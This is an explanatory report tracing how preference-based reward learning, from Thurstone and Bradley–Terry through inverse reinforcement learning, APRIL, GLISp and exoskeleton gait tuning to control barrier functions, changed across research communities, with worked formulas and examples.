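# How preference-based reward learning changed as it moved between research communities

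## What is preference-based reward learning, and what can change when it moves?

Preference-based reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that use people's choices between options to work out what a machine should aim for. A person watches two robot movements, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward function, a rule that gives every behaviour a number. Training then pushes the machine towards behaviour with high numbers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Its parts are much older than chatbots and come from psychology, statistics, control engineering, robotics and AI safety research.

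### Goals that are easier to recognize than to write down

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to favour the actions that earned more. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can see whether a table is clean, but a reward function has to turn a robot's sensor readings into a number, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted.

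The same researchers tried both approaches to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they spent two hours writing a formula that combined the robot's backward rotation with its height and a few other quantities. The robot learned to flip with this formula, but in their view it flipped more elegantly after training on about 900 choices between pairs of video clips, which one evaluator made in less than an hour. This is one trick, and the method's inventors judged the elegance themselves, but it shows the kind of goal for which comparisons are useful.

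Some goals have no correct formula at all. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* presents two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Somebody could eventually write down a physical description of a backflip, but the only standard for the poems is what readers prefer, so nobody can check the learned reward against a true one.

In both cases, the method depends on a result being easier to judge than to produce. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly, but notes that the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard to check as to find. The paper argues that judging is easier again when the user also wants an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

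### The loop, with a robot and a cup

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or words. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as carrying a cup all the way across a room, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A reward model is a reward function learned from human judgments.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered surface. Four features of the movement matter: how upright the cup stays, its distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, and its height above the table. The programmer can list these features, but people find it hard to state how much weight each should have relative to the others. Preference learning estimates these weights in four steps.

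1. A program shows a person two trajectories. Neither has to be good. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, picture a robot with two ways of moving a cup, one that contorts the arm and one that tilts the cup.
2. The person picks one, and the program stores the choice. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues the clips lasted one to two seconds and an average answer took three to five. Evaluators could also call a tie, or say that they could not compare the clips, in which case the program dropped the pair.
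3. The program adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with the recorded choices as well as possible.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to earn a high score from the reward model. (With language models, developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for drifting too far from the starting model.) The improved policy produces new trajectories, and some of these go back to the person.

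The reward model saves human time. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. OpenAI reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience but less than one hour of an evaluator's attention. Leike and colleagues describe this division as separating what the system should achieve, which people teach, from how to achieve it, which the system learns by trial and error. Christiano and colleagues found that returning to the person for fresh comparisons during training, as in step 4, kept the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

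The most closely related method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as a person steering the arm by hand. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), this method needs good demonstrations and struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. People can also judge behaviour they cannot demonstrate, as when someone who cannot guide a seven-jointed arm smoothly sees that it is about to spill the coffee.

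### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Step 3 needs a theory of how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. If options A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

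Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum gives 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the prediction at 73%, because the gap is still 1.

So comparisons teach a program only the differences between scores. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A reward model therefore has no natural zero that separates acceptable from unacceptable. In the data, a choice between two bad ways of carrying a cup looks exactly like a choice between two excellent ones. To deal with the missing zero, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

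The formula also requires people's preferences to be consistent in a strong sense. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the formula follows from a rule about odds. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Every option then has a place on a single line, and a program can predict choices between options that nobody has compared directly.

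Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The cup example shows how this works, using invented numbers and only two features. Trajectory A keeps the cup upright but passes close to the person (uprightness 0.9, distance 0.2). Trajectory B tilts the cup but stays farther away (0.4 and 0.8). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and both weights start at 1, so A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.2. The model therefore gives A a 48% chance of being chosen, but the person picks A. A single correction step of size 1 changes each weight by the probability the model gave to B (0.52) times the difference between A and B on that feature. The weight on uprightness rises to 1.26 and the weight on distance falls to 0.69, which raises the predicted chance of choosing A to 55%. Thousands of such corrections produce a reward model, which is usually a neural network with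 millions or billions of parameters instead of two weights.

The same arithmetic can lead to a wrong conclusion. It lowered the weight on distance, as though the person had accepted a cup of hot coffee close to somebody's arm, but the person may have been watching only the cup. Merker and colleagues account for this possibility in the formula. They tell the person which features to look at and count the answer as evidence about those features alone.

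### The communities and the dates

The method grew in several places, sometimes without contact between them.

- 1927–1928, psychology and mathematics: Louis Thurstone published a model of paired judgments, and Ernst Zermelo devised the formula above for rating chess players.
- 1952–1959, statistics and psychology: Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's formula, and Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, as Hamilton and colleagues recount.
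- 1964, control theory: Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a given controller and looked for every measure of performance that would make it the best one.
- 2000, machine learning: Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning.
- 2011, reinforcement learning: two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from comparisons instead of given rewards, according to Kaufmann and colleagues.
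- By 2016, search engines and recommender systems: clicks were a familiar source of relative judgments, and Jain and colleagues used them as the analogy for teaching a robot.
- 2017, AI alignment (research on making AI systems act as people intend): Christiano and colleagues scaled the loop up to Atari games and simulated robots.
- 2019–2022, language models: researchers moved the loop to text, and ChatGPT made it famous.
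- 2022, robotics: the thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) developed comparisons, rankings and best-of-many choices as ways of teaching robots.
- 2023, language models again: direct preference optimization (DPO) trained models on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Ideas about preference-based reward learning moved between fields in more than one direction, although a list of papers by date suggests that each field simply passed the method to the next. Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from earlier work in reinforcement learning. They also describe it as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from alignment research in which a human and a robot play a game to maximize the human's reward. Ideas have since gone back to economics as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats fitting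 a reward model as estimating a choice model, a standard task for economists. Other closely related fields had little contact. For example, the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are nearly the same.

### What can change while the formula stays the same

When a new community takes up the method, its researchers can keep the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged and still change three things around it. This report compares every move on those three points.

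One thing that can change is what the methods assume about people. Jain and colleagues assume only that a user's corrections improve the robot's movement slightly on average, and Merker and colleagues expect people to overlook some features. The usual method for language models fits one set of scores to the pooled choices of many workers. None of these fully describes human judgment, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that some gap remains even with better choice models.

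The reason for using the method can also change. In *Paired Comparisons*, Ralph Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports as the main applications. Statisticians wanted to describe tastes or rank teams, and had no machine to train. Roboticists turned to comparisons because human demonstrations are often poor, since remote control is awkward and robot arms have many joints. OpenAI's stated reason in 2017 was safety, because a goal written slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. By 2026, Lambert described preference training of language models as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

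Researchers also differ over what counts as success. Christiano and colleagues hid a known reward from the system and measured how much of it the trained policy earned. Where no such reward existed, they judged the policy by watching videos. Merker and colleagues care about how well a robot infers a person's priorities from a few questions. Researchers working on language models commonly count a reward model as a success if the chatbot trained on it does well, whatever the reward model has learned.

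Such changes are easy to miss because researchers do not always write down what they take for granted. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) distinguishes assumptions, which are explicit premises with theoretical backing in some academic field, from presumptions, which are implicit premises that people follow in practice. It lists four assumptions behind RLHF, including that human preferences exist, that they can be measured, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. It also lists six presumptions, including that pairwise choices are a suitable basis for human values, that shifts in a person's preferences do not spoil the reward function, and that one model can represent many users.

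Which of the two lists an item belongs on depends on the field. Some economists treat adding up different people's preferences as a core assumption and others dispute it, while Lambert and colleagues find RLHF practice less strict about it. Alignment researchers had not settled the matter by 2018 either, when Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences to follow and considered one system serving one user. Developers of language models then trained single reward models on many people's choices. The formula can be applied to this pooled data because it doesn't include who made each choice.

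## What was the method for before alignment researchers took it up?

The choice models behind preference-based reward learning were first developed for measurement. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting, the quality of children's drawings and people's opinions on disputed public issues. Statisticians and economists later used similar models to study food and markets. Researchers in computer graphics, recommendation and robotics did not start using them to find or produce what a person would like best until the 2000s and early 2010s.

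### Models that describe choices

Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two weights on two occasions may give two different answers, so he supposed that the impression an object makes varies from one moment to the next. If a judge prefers specimen 1 to specimen 2 almost every time, the two sets of impressions hardly overlap and the specimens lie far apart on the scale. If the judge prefers it 55% of the time, they lie close together. His law turns the proportion into a distance:

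$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the specimens' positions on the scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much each impression varies, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. $x_{12}$ is the proportion of judgments that favor specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. In the simplest case, both impressions vary equally and independently, and the distance between the specimens is 1.41 times $x_{12}$. If a judge picks specimen 1 in 73% of comparisons, $x_{12}$ is 0.61 and the specimens are 0.87 units apart. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, and the same 73% gives a gap of 1 on its scale.

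Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and judged it by its consistency. A specimen should keep its place whichever other specimens the researcher uses to locate it. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he described the ideal case as a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Pooling the answers of many judges took an extra assumption, which he thought safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of a specimen. A pool of chatbot raters would break that condition if half liked jokes and half disliked them.

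The statisticians also had practical purposes. Bradley presented *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation* to a joint meeting of biometricians and horticultural scientists in September 1952, and the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics funded the work under contract. Agresti (1992) explained the Bradley–Terry model with an example of wine-tasters comparing brands of chardonnay two at a time.

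Economists interpreted the same mathematics differently. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value to the person plus a random disturbance, and the person chooses the option with the higher total at that moment. Normal disturbances lead to Thurstone's model, while a logistic curve leads to Bradley–Terry, which is also the two-option case of Luce's choice rule. Daniel McFadden, whose Nobel lecture recounts this history, worked on such models to explain how individuals choose in markets.

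### Why a good description can be a poor target

All of these researchers worked with options that already existed, such as wines, and used the model to summarize what people thought of them. An optimizer uses the same scores to search for the highest-scoring option, which makes errors in the scores much more harmful.

Suppose that 100 wines are equally good, and that the errors in a tasting panel's estimated scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 1.25 too high. The Bradley–Terry model would then predict that 78% of people prefer that wine to an average one, when the true figure is 50%. A shopkeeper who orders the top wine loses little. But a program that can generate millions of new options and search them for the highest score has many more chances to find a large error, including among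 options unlike any that people have judged.

Lambert and colleagues also note that, under the assumptions of reinforcement learning, the same action in the same situation earns a fixed reward, whereas people's preferences change with experience. They add that most reward functions in engineering imply a definite best behaviour, such as using the least energy, but models of human preferences do not. They therefore prefer the term "reward model", which describes how developers use the learned function without implying that it represents human values accurately.

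### The turn to optimization in design tools and recommenders

*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, made the change of purpose explicit in 2007. It describes a computer artist who adjusts sliders for shininess and reflectance until a surface looks right. The artist can recognize the right surface but can't name the settings that produce it. The researchers' program shows two images, records which one the artist prefers, and uses Thurstone's model to estimate a value for every combination of settings. The researchers wanted to find the best image and were "only incidentally interested in modelling outcomes", whereas earlier choice models, they wrote, were meant to predict preferences among a finite set of pairs.

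That aim changed which questions the program asked. Brochu and colleagues chose images by how likely they were to improve on the best one so far, and by how much, and accepted that the model would be poor for other images. A researcher who wants an accurate model of all tastes should instead ask where the model is least certain. In one study, five people had to find a given target image among 38 materials. They needed 8.6 clicks on average when the program looked for improvement and 17.9 when it looked for uncertainty. The participants were matching a picture instead of following their own taste, so the study tested the search more than the model of preference. In simulations with six settings to adjust, neither approach came close to the best answer within 50 questions.

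A second idea came from research on recommender systems. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) studied systems that show a user several products and ask which one is best. The list should include something worth buying, and the user's answer should be informative, two goals that might seem to conflict.

In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, under broad conditions, recommending good options does not conflict with asking informative questions. Suppose a buyer cares only about fuel economy or only about power, with equal probability. Car A scores 10 for economy and 0 for power, and car B the reverse. Car C scores 6 on both and car D 5 on both. C has the highest average, and the other three tie for second. If offered C and D, every buyer would choose C, get a value of 6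 and reveal nothing. If offered A and B, every buyer would get a value of 10 and reveal which kind of buyer they are. The paper shows that when users answer without error, the best list to recommend is also the best single question to ask. When answers follow the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, the best list is still a nearly optimal question.

### APRIL, step by step

Robotics researchers had a harder version of the artist's problem. In swarm robotics, many simple robots act together, and a designer can describe what the swarm should do but not what each robot should be rewarded for. The designer also can't demonstrate the right behaviour for one robot, which rules out inverse reinforcement learning. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) therefore asked the expert only to judge behaviour. Their algorithm, APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), repeats four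 steps.

1. **The robot demonstrates.** It runs a policy, in this case a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. The program groups the readings and movements into recurring situations and describes the run by the share of time spent in each. A run might be 70% driving in the open, 20% turning near a wall and 10% pushing against it, which gives the list (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Nobody has to tell the program which situations matter.

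2. **The expert ranks.** The expert says whether the new run is better than the best one so far. Each answer carries one bit of information.

3. **The program fits a utility.** The utility of a run $u$ is a weighted sum, $w\cdot u$, with one weight per situation. The program finds the weights that minimize

$$F(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot u_{\text{better}}-w\cdot u_{\text{worse}}\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

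The better run in each comparison should outscore the worse one by at least 1. The quantity $\xi_i$ measures any shortfall, and $C$ sets how much reducing shortfalls matters relative to keeping the weights small. This margin rule from machine learning doesn't model choice probabilities, so APRIL doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model.

4. **The program chooses the next policy.** Simply taking the policy with the highest fitted utility would discourage discovery, because situations that no run has yet visited have a weight of zero. For each candidate, the program instead fits the weights twice, once on the supposition that the expert will prefer the candidate ($w^+$) and once on the supposition that the expert will not ($w^-$). It then calculates

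$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w^+\cdot u_{\text{new}}}{F(w^+)}+\frac{w^-\cdot u_{\text{best}}}{F(w^-)}\right]$$

The first term is the value of the new run if it wins, and the second is the value of the old run if the old run wins. Dividing by $F$ gives less weight to an assumption that fits badly with the earlier answers. The candidate with the highest total becomes the next demonstration.

Step 4 approximates Viappiani and Boutilier's criterion for choosing a list of products. A recommender has the attributes of every car in its catalogue, but APRIL has to run a policy to reveal the robot's behaviour, because a tiny change to a neural network can change that behaviour completely. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation loses the original's guarantee of near-optimal questions.

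The arrangement also limits the damage from a wrong score. The expert sees every policy the program selects, so if the program overrates one, the expert corrects the error in the next ranking. This protection depends on the program searching only briefly between rankings, and it weakens when a system trains for a long time against a fixed reward model, as language models later did.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard simulations. In the first, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the second, a policy sets the monthly dose of a cancer drug that shrinks a tumour but poisons the patient. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration and found the best policy after two rounds on the cancer task and about seven on the car task. APRIL matched it after 15 rounds on both, and a general-purpose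 optimizer never did. The researchers concluded that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

All of those rankings came from a program rather than a person. For the cancer task, it preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, and for the car it preferred the run that reached the top sooner or came closest. These simulated rankings were free of the inconsistencies that arise when people get tired or change their minds, and Akrour and colleagues left the effect of mistaken rankings to future work. The result therefore measures how much information the algorithm needs, but it is weak evidence of how many questions a real expert would have to answer. The paper also contains no experiment with a swarm.

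### Other assumptions about the expert

In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues had a more general motive: they wanted learning systems to be able to use more kinds of feedback than numerical rewards. Their program ranks the actions available in a situation, whereas APRIL ranks whole runs. Their program tries each action in a simulator, continues with the current policy, compares the results and learns which actions tend to lead to better results.

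Fürnkranz's group also used the cancer simulation, but treated preferences differently from APRIL. Earlier researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60, which the group considered arbitrary. The group instead ranked survival above death. If the patient survived both treatments, the group ranked one higher only when it was at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity and better on one. Otherwise the group left the treatments unranked. Among 200 simulated patients, the learned policy produced a lower death rate than any fixed dose or random dosing. APRIL's simulated expert added tumour size and toxicity together, which assumes that one unit of either is equally bad. A reward model built on Bradley–Terry scores likewise cannot represent two treatments that a doctor declines to rank.

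In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected to a different demand on the expert. APRIL's predecessor required the expert to judge runs long enough to reveal a policy's overall behaviour. Wilson and colleagues instead used pairs of short clips that began in the same situation, most of them 10 time steps long, because they thought people could judge these more easily. Alignment researchers also chose short clips in 2017.

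Their model of the expert is unusual. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what this policy would have done. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the expected distances of the two clips from the target's behaviour, the chance of choosing clip 1 is

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\Phi\left(\frac{d_2-d_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve that Thurstone used and $\sigma$ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. The program learns a policy directly and never fits a reward function. This works if the expert knows how the task should look. An expert who only cares about the outcome might prefer a successful clip that looks nothing like the target, and the model would misread that answer.

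The method also needed more help from its designers than APRIL did. Wilson and colleagues supplied hand-chosen features of each situation and a simulator that could start from any state. On the valley task, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because the two items in a random pair often looked nearly identical. Choosing questions carefully helped only slightly on two other tasks, which involved a simulated acrobat and a bicycle. A program again answered the questions. It had a good target policy and followed the same rule of choice that the learner assumed, so the experiments could not show whether real people choose that way. The researchers hid the true reward from the learner and used it only to score the result.

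### Where safety appeared

Kaufmann and colleagues now give safety as a reason for learning from human feedback, noting that a badly specified reward could lead a care robot to injure people or a self-driving car to endanger them. In 2011 and 2012, researchers gave practical reasons. Experts could not write the reward or demonstrate the behaviour, and their time was scarce.

Harm appeared in this work as part of the task. Patients could die in the cancer simulations, and the researchers decided how much that mattered through their own rules for answering. When Akrour and colleagues described inverse reinforcement learning, they gave whether a robot bumps into a pedestrian as one example of a feature supplied by an expert. APRIL has no such labelled feature, so an expert who objected to collisions could express this only by ranking runs that contained them. Wilson and colleagues started their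 bicycle close to upright for a statistical reason: once it was out of control, good and bad policies produced almost the same clip.

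## What did control theory contribute, and why does it keep safety outside the learned objective?

Control engineers design systems that hold something steady or on course, such as an autopilot or the cooling of a chemical reactor. One standard approach starts with a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each deviation from the target and each unit of effort. The engineer then calculates the controller that keeps the total cost lowest. The calculation is exact, but somebody has to choose the formula. *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory* (Casti, 1974) called this a problem that designers commonly face. Control theorists therefore also studied the reverse problem of finding the cost function from known behaviour.

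### Kalman's inverse problem

In 1964 Kalman asked which cost functions would make a given controller optimal. He assumed a linear system whose dynamics do not change over time, a linear controller with one input, a quadratic cost, and the ability to measure every state variable.

A one-variable example with invented numbers shows what the answer looks like. Let $x$ be the lean of a balanced broom, which grows by itself unless a controller pushes back with strength $k$:

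$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x+u,\qquad u=-kx,\qquad \text{cost}=\int_0^\infty (q\,x^2+u^2)\,dt$$

The weight $q$ sets how much leaning matters relative to effort. Standard algebra shows that a controller of strength $k$ is optimal when $q=k(k-2)$, so $k=3$ is optimal when $q=3$. A controller with $k=1.5$ also keeps the broom up, as any strength above 1 does, but it is optimal only if $q=-0.75$. A negative $q$ rewards leaning, so no sensible cost function makes this controller optimal.

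Kalman's central theorem extends this test to systems with many variables. It uses the return difference, which engineers find by cutting the feedback loop, sending a signal in at the cut and subtracting what comes back. A stable controller is optimal for some cost if and only if the size of the return difference, relative to the signal, is at least 1 at every frequency. For the broom, with frequency $\omega$, the condition is

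$$\left|1+\frac{k}{i\omega-1}\right|=\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+(k-1)^2}{\omega^2+1}}\ge 1$$

which holds when $k$ is at least 2. A large return difference means that feedback shrinks the effect of a worn or inaccurate component. At $k=3$ it halves the effect of slow changes, and at $k=1.5$ it doubles them. Kalman valued the theorem because it connected optimal control with the older view of feedback as protection against such variation.

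Optimal controllers also have a safety margin that nobody wrote into the cost function. Every optimal controller for the broom has a strength of at least 2 and needs only a little more than 1 to keep the broom up, so it can lose almost half its strength before the broom falls. This guarantee holds only if the equations are right.

### From controllers to rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the same problem for systems that need not be linear and that move between situations with known probabilities. They wanted to teach a machine a skill from an expert's behaviour, and to work out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing.

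Suppose that the expert takes action $a_1$ in every situation. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving between situations under action $a$, $R$ the list of rewards, and $\gamma$ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every other action } a$$

The inverse matrix times $R$ gives the total discounted reward the expert can expect from each situation. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to its reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

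Many rewards pass this test. If a robot can move between a dock and a hallway and always goes to the dock, the condition requires only that the dock's reward be at least as high as the hallway's. Rewards of 10 and −3 fit, and so do 1 and 0.9. Zero for both also fits because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell chose, among the rewards that fit, one that most sharply separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives. Linear programming can find this reward efficiently, but the choice is a convention for which the robot's behaviour gives no evidence.

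*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can learn a policy that performs almost as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. This is enough to copy a skill, but it doesn't establish what the expert wanted.

Comparisons reduce the ambiguity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward of zero everywhere gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so it can't fit a person who prefers the dock nine times out of ten.

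Some of the guarantees in Kalman's setting were lost in the move to reward learning. Ng and Russell kept exact optimality and known transition probabilities, but their condition doesn't test for stability. Later systems that learned from comparisons and trained by trial and error had neither known dynamics nor any proof that the result was optimal. In an essay for Interconnects, Lambert describes a progression from costs, which engineers wrote down, to rewards, which came from an environment or game, and then to preferences, which a program estimates from earlier measurements. He writes that as the problem statements loosened, the resulting systems became "less of solutions and more of best-attempts".

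### Comparisons as a way to tune controllers

Control engineers still had to choose a criterion, and by 2019 some were using comparisons to choose it. *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions* (Bemporad and Piga, 2019) introduced the algorithm now known as GLISp, which searches for a machine's best settings when a person can say which of two results is better but can't score either.

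GLISp begins with a few random settings and asks the person to compare each new result with the best so far. It then fits an estimated cost to the answers:

$$\hat J(\theta)=\sum_k \beta_k\,\phi\big(\epsilon\, d(\theta,\theta_k)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of settings, $\theta_k$ is the $k$th list already tried, and $d$ is the squared distance between them. The function $\phi$ sets the shape of the curve around each tried list, and $\epsilon$ sets its width. The program chooses the weights $\beta_k$ by a margin rule like APRIL's, which gives the preferred list the lower cost.

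The next setting to try is the one that minimizes

$$a(\theta)=\frac{\hat J(\theta)}{\Delta\hat J}-\delta z(\theta)$$

where $\Delta\hat J$ is the range of estimated costs so far and $z$ is zero at settings already tried and grows with distance from them. A larger $\delta$ sends the search further into unknown territory. Any limits on the settings enter this step as a separate list of inequalities, which the person's answers cannot change.

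Bemporad and Piga tested GLISp on ten standard mathematical functions, using a program to answer all the preference questions. They reported that GLISp came closer to the optimum than the Bayesian method of Brochu and colleagues. It was also faster on most of the functions, taking 68 seconds instead of 306 on one with eight variables. Bemporad and Piga warn against using the fitted cost to predict preferences between settings far from those tried.

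*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) applied GLISp to model predictive control. This kind of controller uses a model of the system to predict the next several steps, chooses the inputs with the lowest predicted penalty within stated limits, applies the first input, then repeats the calculation. The engineer has to set how far ahead it predicts, how often it acts and how heavily it penalizes abrupt changes.

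The researchers simulated a chemical reactor with three settings to tune and a car with five. Each case took 50 experiments and 49 comparisons, and Zhu made all the comparisons herself. For the reactor, the team also built a scoring formula by trial and error and used it to tune the controller automatically. The results were similar, but finding the formula took extra work. For the car, which had to overtake a slower vehicle, none of the several formulas the team tried worked, but the comparisons produced a controller they considered satisfactory. Because one researcher was judging her own method in simulation, the results show that the procedure can work but are weak evidence of how other engineers would fare with it.

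Most of the safety requirements were built into the controller before Zhu saw any results. The reactor's coolant had to stay between 284 and 310 kelvin and could change by at most 10 kelvin per step. Limits on outputs are softer. The controller can exceed them with a penalty, so that the calculation always has a solution. Safety also influenced the comparisons. When smooth steering conflicted with keeping a safe distance, for example, Zhu favoured the driving that her experience told her was safer. If a setting makes the system unstable during tuning, the engineer stops the run but can still compare it with another, perhaps by how long each lasted.

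In *C-GLISp* (2021), a person says which of two experiments was better, and also whether each was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. The program fits a separate function to each kind of answer. This helps when nobody can write down the limits in advance.

### Choosing a comfortable walk

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs. Wandercraft's Atalante exoskeleton has 12 powered joints and can walk without crutches. Its designers can calculate stable gaits, or ways of walking, but have no formula for comfort. Even the wearer's energy use doesn't indicate comfort, because the machine does the walking.

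Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, let three able-bodied volunteers choose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each volunteer made 20 trials, compared each gait with the one before, and could ask for a longer or shorter step. Afterwards they walked with three of the gaits in random order, without knowing which ones the program rated highest. All three volunteers ranked them as the program predicted.

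The team then optimized six gait features at once, including step width and pelvic tilt, in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Six able-bodied volunteers made 30 trials each, which gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions per person. Each then compared the gait the program rated highest with four random ones, without knowing that this was a test. Four volunteers preferred the program's choice every time, one did so three times, and one only once. The total was 20 out of 24, against an expected 12 by chance, though outperforming random gaits is a weak test.

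The volunteers also had different preferences. A measure that rewards keeping the body's weight above the point of support predicted all of one volunteer's choices but only half of another's. Tucker and colleagues concluded that probably no single measure captures everyone's preferences. They also expected the preferences of people with paraplegia to differ, but neither study included anyone with paraplegia.

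The volunteers' answers guided the choice of gait only within a library that the designers had calculated in advance, so preferences could not lead to a gait the designers considered unstable. Each gait in the library had to return to the same cycle after the foot hit the ground, which yields stable walking with proper control, and had to respect other physical limits.

### Barrier functions and the robot that would not move

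A fixed library is too small for a robot that meets new obstacles. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, combined comparisons with control barrier functions, which check the robot's commands as it moves. Engineers first define a safe set, the states in which a quantity $h$ is zero or more. For a robot near a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a system counts as safe if it never leaves this set after starting inside it. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available command satisfies

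$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. The limit falls to 10 centimetres per second at 20 centimetres, and to zero at the wall.

A safety filter applies this rule. It takes the command that would lead most directly to the goal and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition. Real robots also stumble and misjudge where obstacles are, so Cosner and colleagues added three margins:

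$$\frac{dh}{dt}-\varphi\lVert L_gh\rVert^2-a-b\lVert v\rVert\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

Here $v$ is the command, and $L_gh$ measures how strongly commands affect $h$. The term with $\varphi$ allows for imperfect execution of commands, and the terms with $a$ and $b$ allow for errors in locating obstacles. The researchers proved that large enough values of $a$ and $b$ keep the robot inside a slightly enlarged safe set. When they calculated such values from worst-case assumptions, the simulated robot was safe but never reached its goal.

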